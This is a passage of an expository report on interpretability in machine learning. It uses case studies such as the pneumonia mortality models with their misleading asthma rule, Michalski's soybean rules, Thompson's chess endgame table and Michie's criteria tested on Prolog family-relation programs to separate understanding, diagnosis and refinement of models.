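# Interpretability, Comprehensibility, and the Diagnosis and Refinement of Machine Learning Models

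## Results, models, diagnosis and refinement

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which a person can understand a learned model or its output. A learned model is what a learning algorithm produces from data, such as a list of rules, a decision tree, a formula or a network of numerical weights. People usually understand the algorithm because someone designed it, but the model is learned rather than designed, so it may contain patterns that no one expected or would want.

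People try to understand learned models for different reasons. A doctor may want to know why a model gave one patient a high risk. Others may want to understand everything the model has learned, find its faults, or fix them. Writing on the subject often conflates these four aims, as if understanding a model were enough to find its faults and know how to fix them. A medical project from the 1990s shows how the aims are connected and how much they can differ.

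### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, a group of doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh, set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those in danger and treat the rest as outpatients. They had the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record held 46 facts from around the time of admission, including age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. It also showed whether the patient had survived the stay, and about 11 percent had not. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these records and tested them on the other 4,352.

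Four kinds of model come up again and again in arguments about interpretability, and the project tried some version of each.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions about a case (is the patient over 65? is the pulse above 125?), and the answers lead down one path to a prediction.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements read from the top until one applies. The Pittsburgh rule learner instead used a set of rules in which every rule that fits a patient contributes a weighted vote. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives two examples: a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5 is at low risk, and a patient with a systolic blood pressure under 60 is at high risk.

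An additive model scores each variable separately and adds up the scores. Logistic regression, the standard method in medical statistics, is the simplest kind, in which each score is a fixed weight times the variable's value.

A neural network passes the variables through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to it, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the known outcomes. The pneumonia network had 63 inputs, eight units in its middle layer and about 600 weights. One weakness of such networks, according to Cooper and colleagues, is that people find it hard to inspect what the networks have learned or to add medical knowledge missing from the data.

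All eight models were similarly accurate, as measured by the share of patients who died among those a model had predicted to survive. These rates were within one percentage point of each other. Among the 30 percent of patients a model rated safest, fewer than 1.5 percent died.

A second dataset produced a wider gap, which later accounts tend to quote. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used data on 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home, to predict severe complications and intensive care as well as death. They scored models by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the bad outcome above a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best neural network reached 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression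 had scored 0.828 with 1,200 training cases and got worse with all 1,601, which Cooper and colleagues thought might be due to how they selected its variables. A set of just 35 rules scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the network. Using a readable model therefore probably lowered AUC only slightly here, by much less than the difference between 0.86 and 0.77.

The project nonetheless regarded the neural networks as its most accurate models, and decided against trying them on patients. The reason was a rule. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that on one of the datasets the rule learner had produced "HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)": people with asthma are less likely than others to die of pneumonia. (The papers of the 1990s list asthma as a variable but print other rules as their examples. The story therefore rests on this later account,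 though Rich Caruana, its first author, had worked on the original comparisons.)

The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die was true of the records. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. Using the rule to decide admissions would be dangerous, because the hospital would withhold the intensive care that had lowered these patients' death rate.

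The researchers had anticipated this kind of problem in general terms. Their larger dataset contained only hospital patients, and Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997 that using it required assuming that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They could not test this assumption with an ideal experiment, because sending severely ill patients home at random would be unethical. They needed the rule to discover that the assumption fails for patients with asthma.

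The rule learner had found that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, so the neural networks had surely found it too. The project could have tried to correct this by retraining the networks without the asthmatic patients, removing the asthma variable, or relabelling those patients as deaths. But Caruana and colleagues say the project rejected the networks because of what else they might have learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also get aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective, and nobody would have known. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the project could fix this by changing one weight.

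Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a more flexible additive model. Its form is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to log odds, and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one variable, of whatever shape the data suggest, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of variables. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 pairs, so a person can look at the whole of it as 56 graphs. A graph's height is a contribution to risk: one point upward multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

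The additive model scored an AUC of 0.8576 on the test patients, against 0.8493 for boosted trees, 0.8460 for random forests (both of which combine too many decision trees for anyone to read) and 0.8432 for logistic regression. The results table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues put the old network's lead over logistic regression on these patients at about 0.02. The additive model's lead is 0.014, so the two models probably had similar scores.

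The model's asthma graph showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. An expert can delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the overall level of predicted risk roughly unchanged. Redrawing one requires outside knowledge, because the records do not show what happens to asthmatic patients who don't receive aggressive treatment.

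### Four aims that come apart

Reading a model, finding its fault and fixing that fault are separate steps. Any of them can fail, and people can find a fault without being able to read the model, or fix one without having identified it.

A single result can be explained without examining the whole model. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. It used 3,956 variables for each of 195,901 training patients and produced more than 4,000 graphs. They did not try to go through them all, but took three patients and sorted the graphs by how much each added to that patient's risk. One patient had a predicted probability of 0.93, mostly because of 40 previous hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. This explanation is good, and it is exact because the contributions add up to the prediction.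 But someone could read a hundred like it and still not know what the model does with a variable that none of those patients had.

Comprehending a model is not enough to diagnose it. The asthma graph shows precisely what the model does with asthma, but a reader with no medical knowledge would see nothing wrong. An insurer might rightly see nothing wrong either, since Caruana points out that the unedited model suits health insurance, where the question is how patients fare under the care they actually get. The model needs repair only for deciding on admissions. The fault is a mismatch between the model and its purpose, so a reader who looks at the model alone can miss it.

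The 2015 model also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as for asthma, earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s project had chosen readable models in order to catch unexpected faults, but they note that it recognised neither of these. The readable models of the time may not have contained these patterns, or people may have overlooked them. The new graphs also revealed patterns without explaining them. For example, the curve for age jumps at 67, and the researchers could not say whether that reflected retirement, a change of insurance or noise in the data.

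It is just as possible to diagnose a model without understanding it. Researchers on the project inferred the neural network's asthma pattern from a different model trained on similar data, rather than from the network itself. Anyone could have confirmed the pattern by giving the network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the outputs, which would not have required understanding its several hundred weights.

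Refinement also doesn't require anyone to know how the network computes its answer. All three proposed repairs change the data or the inputs, though they are not equally good. Caruana and colleagues remark that relabelling patients as deaths confuses the care people received with what happened to them. Removing the asthma variable shifts the scores for variables correlated with it, so those variables may pick up part of the asthma effect. Caruana later advised keeping the variable in the model, where people can see it. But these objections concern whether a repair works, and one can raise them about a model that no one understands.

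Comprehension therefore seems to offer some chance of noticing faults that nobody has thought to test for. That was the project's own argument, and it is a serious one. We cannot tell from the pneumonia case how good that chance is, because people reading the model found one fault but apparently overlooked at least two others.

### Understanding, diagnosis, refinement

*Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives a classification that fits much of this work. It surveys tools that visualize a model so that experts can work on it, and divides them by purpose into understanding, diagnosis and refinement. Understanding means finding out why models behave as they do and why they differ. Diagnosis means finding out why a training process "fails to converge or does not achieve an acceptable performance". Refinement means using what one has learned to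 improve the model's performance and robustness.

Their example of diagnosis is a wheel-shaped chart that shows which classes a classifier confuses with which, so that an expert can choose better input variables. In their example of refinement, a user looks over a display of the training samples, picks 43 of them by hand and gets a classifier with 97.43 percent accuracy. They give two examples of understanding. One tool shows why a network classed a particular point in a brain scan as not being brain tissue (mainly because of its position). Another plots how a network represents all its test samples before and after training. Because the first tool explains a result and the second gives information about the model, this report splits understanding into two aims, which turns their three categories into four.

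Liu and colleagues' definition of diagnosis does not cover the pneumonia network's problem, because its training had gone well and its scores were at least as good as any other model's. Better testing of the usual kind would not have helped, because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same care. The asthma pattern improves the score on such a test, so a model with the pattern corrected would probably score slightly lower.

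Diagnosis now commonly includes finding faults in models that score well, because, as Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, people ask for interpretability when test scores do not fully capture the real-world consequences of mistakes. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) list detecting and correcting bias from the training data among the main uses of interpretability. Test scores can miss this bias, since a biased model can do very well on equally biased test data.

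From here on, this report uses "diagnosis" in the wider sense of finding out what is wrong with a model or its training, and why, whether or not any score shows it. A fault is a departure from what the model was meant to learn, even if it has not yet caused a visible error. Refinement means using what was found to change the model, its data or its training. The wider sense makes diagnosis harder to judge. When a model has excellent scores, an expert does not know at the start whether there is a problem, or later whether it has gone away, whereas an expert whose training run has failed knows both.

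### "Interpretable" and "comprehensible"

The terms for understanding a model are less clearly defined than the terms for fixing it. Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the term covered several distinct ideas, two of which are particularly useful.

A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and, given the inputs, work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. Ambrosino and colleagues, in the Pittsburgh project, hoped for something similar for practical reasons. They wanted a model simple enough for a physician to do the sums on paper. Decomposability is a less strict requirement than simulatability. Each input, parameter and calculation should make sense by itself, as a tree node does when it stands for "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".

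Whether a model passes the first test, being simple enough to grasp as a whole, depends very little on its type. Lipton argues that a long rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and the pneumonia models support this. The rule sets in the 1997 comparison had between 90 and 427 rules, and the largest contained 1,040 conditions, while the network had about 600 weights. Nobody could hold either in mind. But a person can read and understand one rule without the rest, and can learn almost nothing from one weight. This decomposability made it possible to find the asthma rule, and to find the asthma graph among the other 55.

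Decomposability can mislead, because a part of a model that is clear on its own can seem to mean something different when the model's other features change. Lipton notes that the weight on flu vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Other authors have tried to fix the vocabulary by defining each term separately, but their definitions conflict. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, call a system interpretable if a user can study and understand how it mathematically maps inputs to outputs. They call it comprehensible if it outputs symbols, such as words or images, that let the user relate the input to the output. Such a system can be entirely opaque inside. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define comprehensibility as a learning algorithm's ability to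 represent what it has learned in a form people can understand, a definition they trace to a postulate by Ryszard Michalski from the 1980s. They describe interpretability in one place as a passive property of the model, how far it makes sense to an observer, and a little later as the ability to explain or give meaning in understandable terms.

If the pneumonia network had printed "young, normal blood pressure, asthma" beside each low-risk prediction, it could be comprehensible, though not interpretable, under Doran and colleagues' definitions. It would not be comprehensible under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, because what it had learned would still be stored in 600 unreadable weights. Logistic regression is interpretable under both sets of definitions, for somewhat different reasons. A claim that a method "improves comprehensibility" can therefore be true under one paper's definition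 and false under another's, with no disagreement about the facts.

Interpretability is used here as the general term for how far a person can make sense of a model or its results in any of these ways. Interpretability of results is how far a person can see why the model gave a particular output, such as one patient's risk. Comprehensibility is how far a person can grasp what the model as a whole has learned. The opaque network with printed labels would have some interpretability of results, if the labels are accurate, but very little comprehensibility. A readable model is one that people can read directly, like the rule set or the 56 graphs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions call for such models. A post hoc explanation is a separate account of a model's behaviour that another method produces after training.

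This leaves open what it means to understand a model. It might depend on the concepts the model uses, its size, or what people can do after studying it, and a model can be understandable by one of these criteria but not by another.

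## The view that machines should reason in human concepts

One of the earliest answers was that a learned model should consist of concepts people already use. Ryszard Michalski, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who wrote programs that learn rules from examples, made this a formal requirement in 1983 and called it the comprehensibility postulate. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) notes that he considered it "crucial" to this kind of learning.

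### Michalski's postulate

Michalski wanted a learning program to produce symbolic descriptions, such as rules built from named attributes. The pneumonia project's rule sets qualify, but its neural network does not.

The description should also resemble, in meaning and structure, what a human expert might produce after studying the same cases, so being readable is not enough. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. This model is easy to follow, but it has nothing to do with what people know about the weather.

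Each component of the description should be a single "chunk", the psychologists' word for a group of details that people hold in memory as one item, and should translate directly into ordinary language. For example, "low blood pressure" is a chunk to a doctor, but a weighted sum of nineteen laboratory values is not.

Michalski's remaining requirement was that descriptions combine quantitative and qualitative concepts. Michalski and Kaufman (1997), in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, mention one way to do this, in which a program finds equations that fit the data, along with the qualitative conditions under which each applies. For example, an engineer might get a formula for the flow through a pipe that applies when a certain valve is open.

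The requirement that a machine's description resemble an expert's is the hardest of these to interpret. The pneumonia project's asthma rule was symbolic and easy to put into words, and people noticed it because no doctor would have written it. If the postulate ruled out conclusions that experts reject, it would hide the faults that readable models are supposed to reveal. Michalski probably meant that the description should resemble an expert's in form rather than in its conclusions, since he wanted his programs to find unknown regularities and express them in terms natural to people.

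Similarity to an expert's descriptions is also hard to build into a program. In *Natural Induction and Conceptual Clustering* (2006), Michalski, Kaufman and colleagues describe a method that they say gives equal emphasis to accuracy and understandability. Their program, AQ21, first scores candidate rules by how well they fit the examples and keeps only those that score close to the best. It then picks the simplest of these, where each "and" in a rule set adds 4 points of complexity and each "or" adds 10. Neither step measures whether an expert would describe the cases in a similar way. Fürnkranz and colleagues complain that this is typical, and that researchers have rarely done more about the postulate than equate comprehensibility with simplicity.

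According to one of AQ21's results, a childhood brain tumour has probably spread if the activity of Gene-1611 is at most 100.9, that of Gene-1036 is between −41.76 and 160.8, and that of Gene-914 is at most 121.5, or if the activity of Gene-1783 is at least 96.6. This is a short sentence that a doctor can read, but "between −41.76 and 160.8" is a range that happened to fit 28 training examples, not a concept that doctors have.

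### The soybean rules

In his best-known study, from the 1970s, Michalski worked with R. L. Chilausky and the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen to compare two ways of giving a computer the knowledge to diagnose soybean diseases. In one, the researchers asked pathologists how they made their diagnoses and wrote the answers down as rules. In the other, they gave a learning program several hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed, and it produced its own rules.

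*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes the resulting system, which covered 17 diseases and used 41 facts that a grower could report without a microscope. In the pathologists' rule for powdery mildew, three significant conditions carry 80 percent of the weight: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and there is mildew on their upper surface. Two confirming conditions, low rainfall and a normal or high temperature, carry the other 20 percent. A plant that meets every condition except low rainfall scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. In the worked example, the same plant scores 0.79 for downy mildew, so the system suggests powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative. If the mildew is on the underside of the leaves instead, downy mildew comes first.

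On 340 test cases, the learned rules ranked the right disease first 97.6 percent of the time and the pathologists' rules 71.8 percent. Both sets of rules gave between two and three suggestions per plant, and the gap is much smaller if all of these count. The learned rules included the right disease in every case and the pathologists' rules in 96.9 percent of cases. The pathologists' rules therefore usually suggested the right disease but were worse at ranking it.

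Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, gives different figures, apparently from an earlier run with 19 diseases and 376 test cases. The learned rules were over 99 percent accurate, and Jacobsen's were 83 percent. Jacobsen worked hard to raise his rules' accuracy to 93 percent, then adopted the machine's rules as his reference material.

Some of the pathologists' disadvantage may have come from mistakes in writing their rules down. In a 1991 note, which Bloedorn (1992) circulated as *Soybean data explanation*, Marion Edwards reported that the pathologists' rule for one kind of root rot required below-normal rainfall, although all ten cases in the public data had above-normal rainfall. She could not reproduce the published results, but this is weak evidence against the headline figures because the public data contained contradictions and differed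 from the original study's data.

The result supports Donald Michie's explanation that experts are better at making decisions than at describing how they make them. Michie, who led artificial intelligence research at Edinburgh, reported that in his laboratory's tests, the more complex a skill was, the less of it experts could put into words. He therefore preferred to have experts supply examples and let a program learn the rules. The expert then reads the rules on a screen and considers whether she understands them and can check them in her head. If she dislikes part of them, she usually supplies more examples and lets the program try again. Comprehension, diagnosis and refinement thus form a single loop, in which the test each time is whether the expert understands the rules.

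The soybean study did not show that the learned rules resembled an expert's. To illustrate their notation, Michalski and colleagues describe purple seed stain as a disease of September or October in which the seeds are abnormal and discoloured purple. The learned rule for the same disease has two alternatives, one of which requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, with no condition on colour. These conditions may be enough to tell purple seed stain from the other 16 diseases, but they do not describe it, and they would probably also match a new disease that damaged seeds without shrinking them. A pathologist could read this rule easily but learn little from it about the disease.

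The pathologists' knowledge also differed in form from the program's. They gave some symptoms more weight than others and treated some as relevant only at certain times of year. Michalski and colleagues acknowledge that expressing such knowledge in the plain combinations of "and" and "or" that the program produced may make the rules very long and leave them with no direct relationship to what people said.

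A later experiment also showed that someone can understand all of a system's rules and still not know what it will predict. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* (1986), Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues reduced a set of rules for predicting whether breast cancer would return to two rules with seven conditions in total. The short version was right for 68 percent of patients, compared with 64 percent for the five specialists they tested. But when a patient fits neither rule, the system uses a separate formula to work out which rule is the closer match, so the prediction can't be read from the rules alone.

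### Thompson's table

Michie reached the same view as Michalski because he worried about control. *The Creative Computer*, by Michie and Johnston (1984), opens with cases in which people could not follow the machines they were running. In the first minutes of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, more than 100 alarms went off and the operators could not work out what was wrong. At a Dutch steel mill, new automation lowered output because operators who did not understand the control program stood back and intervened too late. Neither system was learned from data, and better displays might have helped in both cases. The problem in Michie's main example, which comes from chess, is harder to fix that way.

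In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program that played the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. He had used a computer to work backwards through all the possible positions, about four million, and store the best move for each in a table, without giving the program any principles of play. To play, the program looked up the current position in the table and made the stored move. When it had the rook, this was the move that delayed defeat longest.

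The side with the queen can force a win from almost any starting position, and chess masters normally expect to manage it. Thompson invited two International Masters at the conference to try, the former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day. They failed again and again, although every position was winning. Players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, because the rook needs the king's protection. The program separated them repeatedly, whenever a precise line of play let it survive longer that way.

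Berliner and Day wanted to know what the strategy was, but Thompson could not explain it and the program offered no explanation. The answer to every question was that the move was in the table. A human player might explain a move by saying that White must now drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. The table contained no goals, risks or plans, so it could not provide such an explanation.

### The human window

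Michie and Johnston generalised from this case. A computer can solve a hard problem by storing the answers in advance or by working them out as needed. These methods are two ends of a scale, and people cannot follow the machine at either end.

Thompson's program uses a great deal of memory to store a table and does almost no reasoning, so there are no steps to show when someone asks why it made a move. Explaining how the table was made would not help much either, because the explanation would describe a vast backward calculation.

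A program at the reasoning end stores little and looks ahead through possible moves, replies and further moves until it finds the best line. It can fully explain its choice by printing every position it considered, but there might be a million of them, or a hundred million. Michie and Johnston put the brain's speed at about 18 simple discriminations a second, and its short-term memory at about seven items. At that speed, a reader would need more than 15 hours to make just one discrimination about each of a million positions, and would have forgotten nearly all of them by the end.

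The narrow band between the two ends, where a system stores and reasons on a human scale, is what Michie called the human window. A chess master works inside it, making short calculations from a stock of familiar patterns. How well a system performs doesn't determine whether it is in the window. Thompson's table was well outside it and played perfectly, but another system just as far outside could play badly.

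The window is a useful idea, but Michie and Johnston do not say where its limits are, so it is hard to tell whether a particular model is inside it. Later researchers have tried to define these limits. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes a "cognitive window" with two limits, one of which concerns how many candidate rules a person would have to search through to find the right one.

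### "Not only scrutable but refutable"

Thompson's table did no harm, since losing at chess is not dangerous. Michie and Johnston ask what would happen if a similar system ran an air traffic network or an air defence system. Suppose it sends a group of flights to Dallas for no apparent reason, a decision as odd as separating the king and rook. The supervisors have to decide whether the system has broken down or has found a solution they would never have thought of. If it can only repeat its answer, they have no basis for deciding. Michie and Johnston therefore demand that a system's decisions be "not only scrutable but refutable", so that people can see the grounds for a decision and find out if those grounds are bad. An officer warned of twenty incoming missiles, for example, needs to be able to ask what the warning is based on before acting on it.

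The chess example also shows a difficulty with this demand, because the masters were wrong about positions that the table had right. If Berliner and Day had supervised the program and been able to overrule it, their principle of keeping the king and rook together would have led them to cancel some of its best moves. An explanation in familiar concepts lets people check a decision against their beliefs, which helps only as far as those beliefs are true. In an ending like this one, people would first need a new concept for the positions where separating the two pieces is safe.

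Michie and Johnston argue that designers must change how the machine represents the problem, because people cannot change the basic structure of their own minds. They reject the alternative of leaving the system as it is and adding a program that explains it. They compare putting a friendly front end on an alien system to handing out powerful telescopes in Dover so that people can look at the Eiffel Tower, which the curve of the earth would still hide. Similarly, a better interface to Thompson's table would still have only positions and moves to display.

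This argument is strong against the table, but it doesn't show that every post hoc explanation must fail. A separate program could search the table for patterns that people can use. Michie proposed this a year later, when he suggested using learning programs to reduce giant tables to compact rules. The telescope comparison does establish that someone has to find the human concepts, because they are not already in the table and a better display would not reveal them.

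Michie and Johnston also consider an objection about efficiency. Brains and computers have very different strengths, such as a computer's ability to search a million positions, so the best method for one will rarely be the best for the other, and it seems perverse to make programmers copy human limitations. Michie and Johnston accept this if efficient use of the machine is all that matters. They reply that computers keep getting cheaper and people do not, so it is worth giving up some of the machine's performance to save people's time and keep them in control.

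They want openness where a problem is so hard that people and machines must solve it together, or where lives or the economy depend on the answer. They accept a black box in other cases, such as when a program draws up a better work schedule than a manager can and the manager is happy with it.

The reply is convincing about computing costs, which have fallen. It is weaker if transparency reduces accuracy, because cheaper computers do not compensate a patient for a wrong diagnosis. Michie and Johnston's own medical example is awkward for them. They describe a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could save lives but could not explain its diagnoses, and doctors used it only under pressure from their superiors. This shows that doctors disliked the black box, but not that they would have treated patients better with a less accurate program they understood. In the pneumonia project,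 the readable models were about as accurate as the others, so there was little need to choose between transparency and accuracy, but this is not guaranteed in general.

Vlaanderen (1994) takes a position between the two sides in *The Mismatch Between Human and Machine Knowledge*. She calls it an "imitation fallacy" to think that a machine must do a job as people do it, and points out that nobody regards wheels as artificial legs. But she adds that people deal with an expert system constantly while building and using it, so its way of handling information has to be compatible with theirs. On this view, the machine can reason in its own way as long as people can understand the parts they work with. Michie would ask how anyone could make sure those parts were accurate if people couldn't understand the reasoning behind them.

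Machine learning mostly developed in line with the efficiency objection. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues recount in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* that Michie judged learning programs in the 1980s by both predictive accuracy and comprehensibility, but definitions from the 1990s tended to keep only accuracy, which was easier to measure. Michie had tried to make comprehensibility testable too, with his weak, strong and ultra-strong criteria for machine learning.

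### Structured induction

Even symbolic rules learned by a program can fall outside the human window. In the late 1970s Ross Quinlan wrote ID3, which learns decision trees from examples, and tried it on chess endgames. The trees classified positions accurately, but they were large and tangled, and chess players could not make sense of them. A reader can understand each question in such a tree but cannot see why the questions come in that order, or what a player would call the group of positions at the end of a branch.

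Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie at Edinburgh, developed structured induction to deal with this. A chess expert first breaks the main question into smaller ones. In an ending with king and rook against king and pawn, the main question is whether the side with the rook can win. Smaller questions might include whether that side can delay the pawn's promotion, and the expert can divide these again. The program then learns a small tree for each question from examples. The answer to each smaller question becomes an input to the tree above it, under a name the expert chose.

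A human expert supplies the concepts, and the program works out exactly when each one applies. This suits experts, who in Michie's view struggle to state whole rules but can readily say which features matter. The method also makes diagnosis easier, because the expert can trace a wrong answer at the top to one small tree and supply new examples for that tree without changing the rest. Shapiro and Michie later built a facility that used the learned trees to produce comments on play. Michie thought that rule sets structured this way could be valuable to experts as reference works, even if nobody ran them on a computer.

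The drawback is that someone must already know how to divide up the problem. A strong player can do this for many endgames, but it would have been much harder for Thompson's endgame, because the table's best defence depended on distinctions that even International Masters did not make.

### What readable rules leave out

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections, seemed to be an example of what Michie wanted. Doctors supplied its rules, so its concepts were human from the start. Michie and Johnston praise it because, unlike the abdominal pain program, it could display the rules it had used when a doctor asked how it had reached a conclusion.

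William Clancey, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In 1983 he reported that the rules were not enough for teaching, and that people who had not written them found them hard to modify. One rule was that patients under eight should not get the antibiotic tetracycline. The rule is easy to read, but it leaves out the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. A doctor who knows the reason, unlike someone who has only the rule, can see that stained teeth might be acceptable if no other drug would save the child, and can see what evidence would justify changing the age limit.

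Clancey found that the order of conditions could hide reasons as well. One of MYCIN's meningitis rules checked that the patient was over 17 before checking whether the patient was an alcoholic. The age condition was there largely to stop the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but it looked like any other medical evidence. A person revising the rule might reasonably delete the condition as irrelevant to the disease, or spend time looking for a medical reason for the risk to change at 17.

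## The view that comprehensibility is measured by human performance

Clancey judged MYCIN's rules by whether students could learn medicine from them. In 1988 Michie turned a similar idea into a standard for machine learning. On this view, one tests whether a learned model is comprehensible by giving it to people and measuring how well they then do the task, without having to decide whether the model has the right form or uses the right concepts.

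### Michie's three criteria

Michie set three criteria for machine learning, each harder to meet than the last. A learning program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it can also teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who have only studied the data.

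The pneumonia network meets only the weak criterion, and the soybean rules meet the strong one. They may also have met the ultra-strong criterion, since Jacobsen adopted them as his reference material, but the published accounts don't report whether his own diagnoses improved. Testing the ultra-strong criterion requires a comparison with people who study only the data, because anyone who spends an hour on soybean cases will probably get better at diagnosing them, even without the rules.

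The ultra-strong criterion went untested for almost thirty years. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues attributed this to the lack of a way to measure whether people understand a set of rules (*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, 2018). They adapted a school reading test in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it, some requiring inference. In their version, an adult reads a logic program, a set of if-then rules about named relations, and answers questions about what follows from it.

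On this view, the comprehensibility of a program P for a group of people S, written C(S, P), is the average accuracy with which members of the group can use P to classify new, randomly chosen cases after studying P briefly and without looking at it again. The score depends on both the program and the group, so the same program might score 0.9 with programmers and 0.5 with plant pathologists.

Two other measures describe how people come to understand a program. Inspection time is the average time they study the program before using it. Predicate recognition is the proportion of readers who correctly identify a relation that has been given a meaningless name, such as recognizing that "q1" means "father".

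The last pair of definitions makes Michie's ultra-strong criterion testable. Unaided comprehension, C(S, E), is people's accuracy on new cases after studying only the examples E. Machine-aided comprehension, C(S, M(E)), is their accuracy after studying the program that a learning algorithm M produced from those examples. The algorithm is an ultra-strong learner for that task and that group if machine-aided comprehension is higher than unaided comprehension.

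A rule can be more comprehensible on this view than on Michalski's. AQ21's ranges of gene activity fit his postulate poorly, but a doctor with the rule and a patient's test results could apply them without a mistake. The rule would do well on a performance test, at least if the doctor could remember the numbers.

### Family relations

Muggleton and colleagues first tried their measures on 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück. All had taken a course in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of such rules. Each student saw a family tree and four programs, which defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The programs called each of these relations simply "p". The grandparent program had four rules:

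- p(X, Y) if father(X, Z) and father(Z, Y)
- p(X, Y) if father(X, Z) and mother(Z, Y)
- p(X, Y) if mother(X, Z) and mother(Z, Y)
- p(X, Y) if mother(X, Z) and father(Z, Y)

The first rule means that X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of some person Z who is the father of Y. For each program, the students answered seven questions, such as whether p holds between Mary and Jo, or which people p relates to Bob. They also had to give p an ordinary name.

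The researchers varied three things. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", while others saw "q1" and "q2" and a tree of people with two-letter names. Some had to name the relation before answering the questions, and others afterwards. Two of each student's four programs used an extra relation, equivalent to "parent", which shortens the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three.

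Students who named a relation correctly also answered more questions correctly. For grandparent, they averaged 6.56 out of 7, compared with 5.04 for students who gave a wrong name. For ancestor, the averages were 5.75 and 3.08. It is unclear which caused which. Having to think of a name first did not raise scores, so perhaps people can name a relation because they have already understood it. Students with longer inspection times also tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.38), which suggests that taking longer is a sign of difficulty.

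Ancestor was the hardest program. Only 32 of the 78 students named it correctly, although it has four rules, while 54 named great-grandparent, which has up to eight. Ancestor was probably harder because its program refers to itself, making X an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of an ancestor of Y. The extra "parent" relation made programs shorter but did not generally help students. Its effect was close to significant only for great-grandparent, with meaningless names, among students who named the relation last.

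The definition requires participants to use a program "without further sight", but the trial made this easier by displaying the program again on the page with the first question. The scores therefore show how well students could work through rules in front of them, and are weaker evidence of what they had learned from reading the rules earlier.

### The disguised chemistry task

A second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion with 43 other students at Osnabrück. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent problem as chemistry. The people in the family tree became substances called aa, ab and so on, fatherhood and motherhood became two kinds of reaction, and "grandparent of" became "exothermic". Students saw a list of reactions and ten test results, five pairs of substances that were exothermic and five that were not. Metagol, a system that learns logic programs from examples,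 had produced the same four rules as before, now expressed in chemical terms.

The researchers asked 22 of the students to work out the concept from the examples. Thirteen tried to write down a rule and one succeeded. The researchers left this student, who had full marks throughout, out of the comparison. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a second test of the same kind. The 21 students in the other group saw the rules without looking for them first and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

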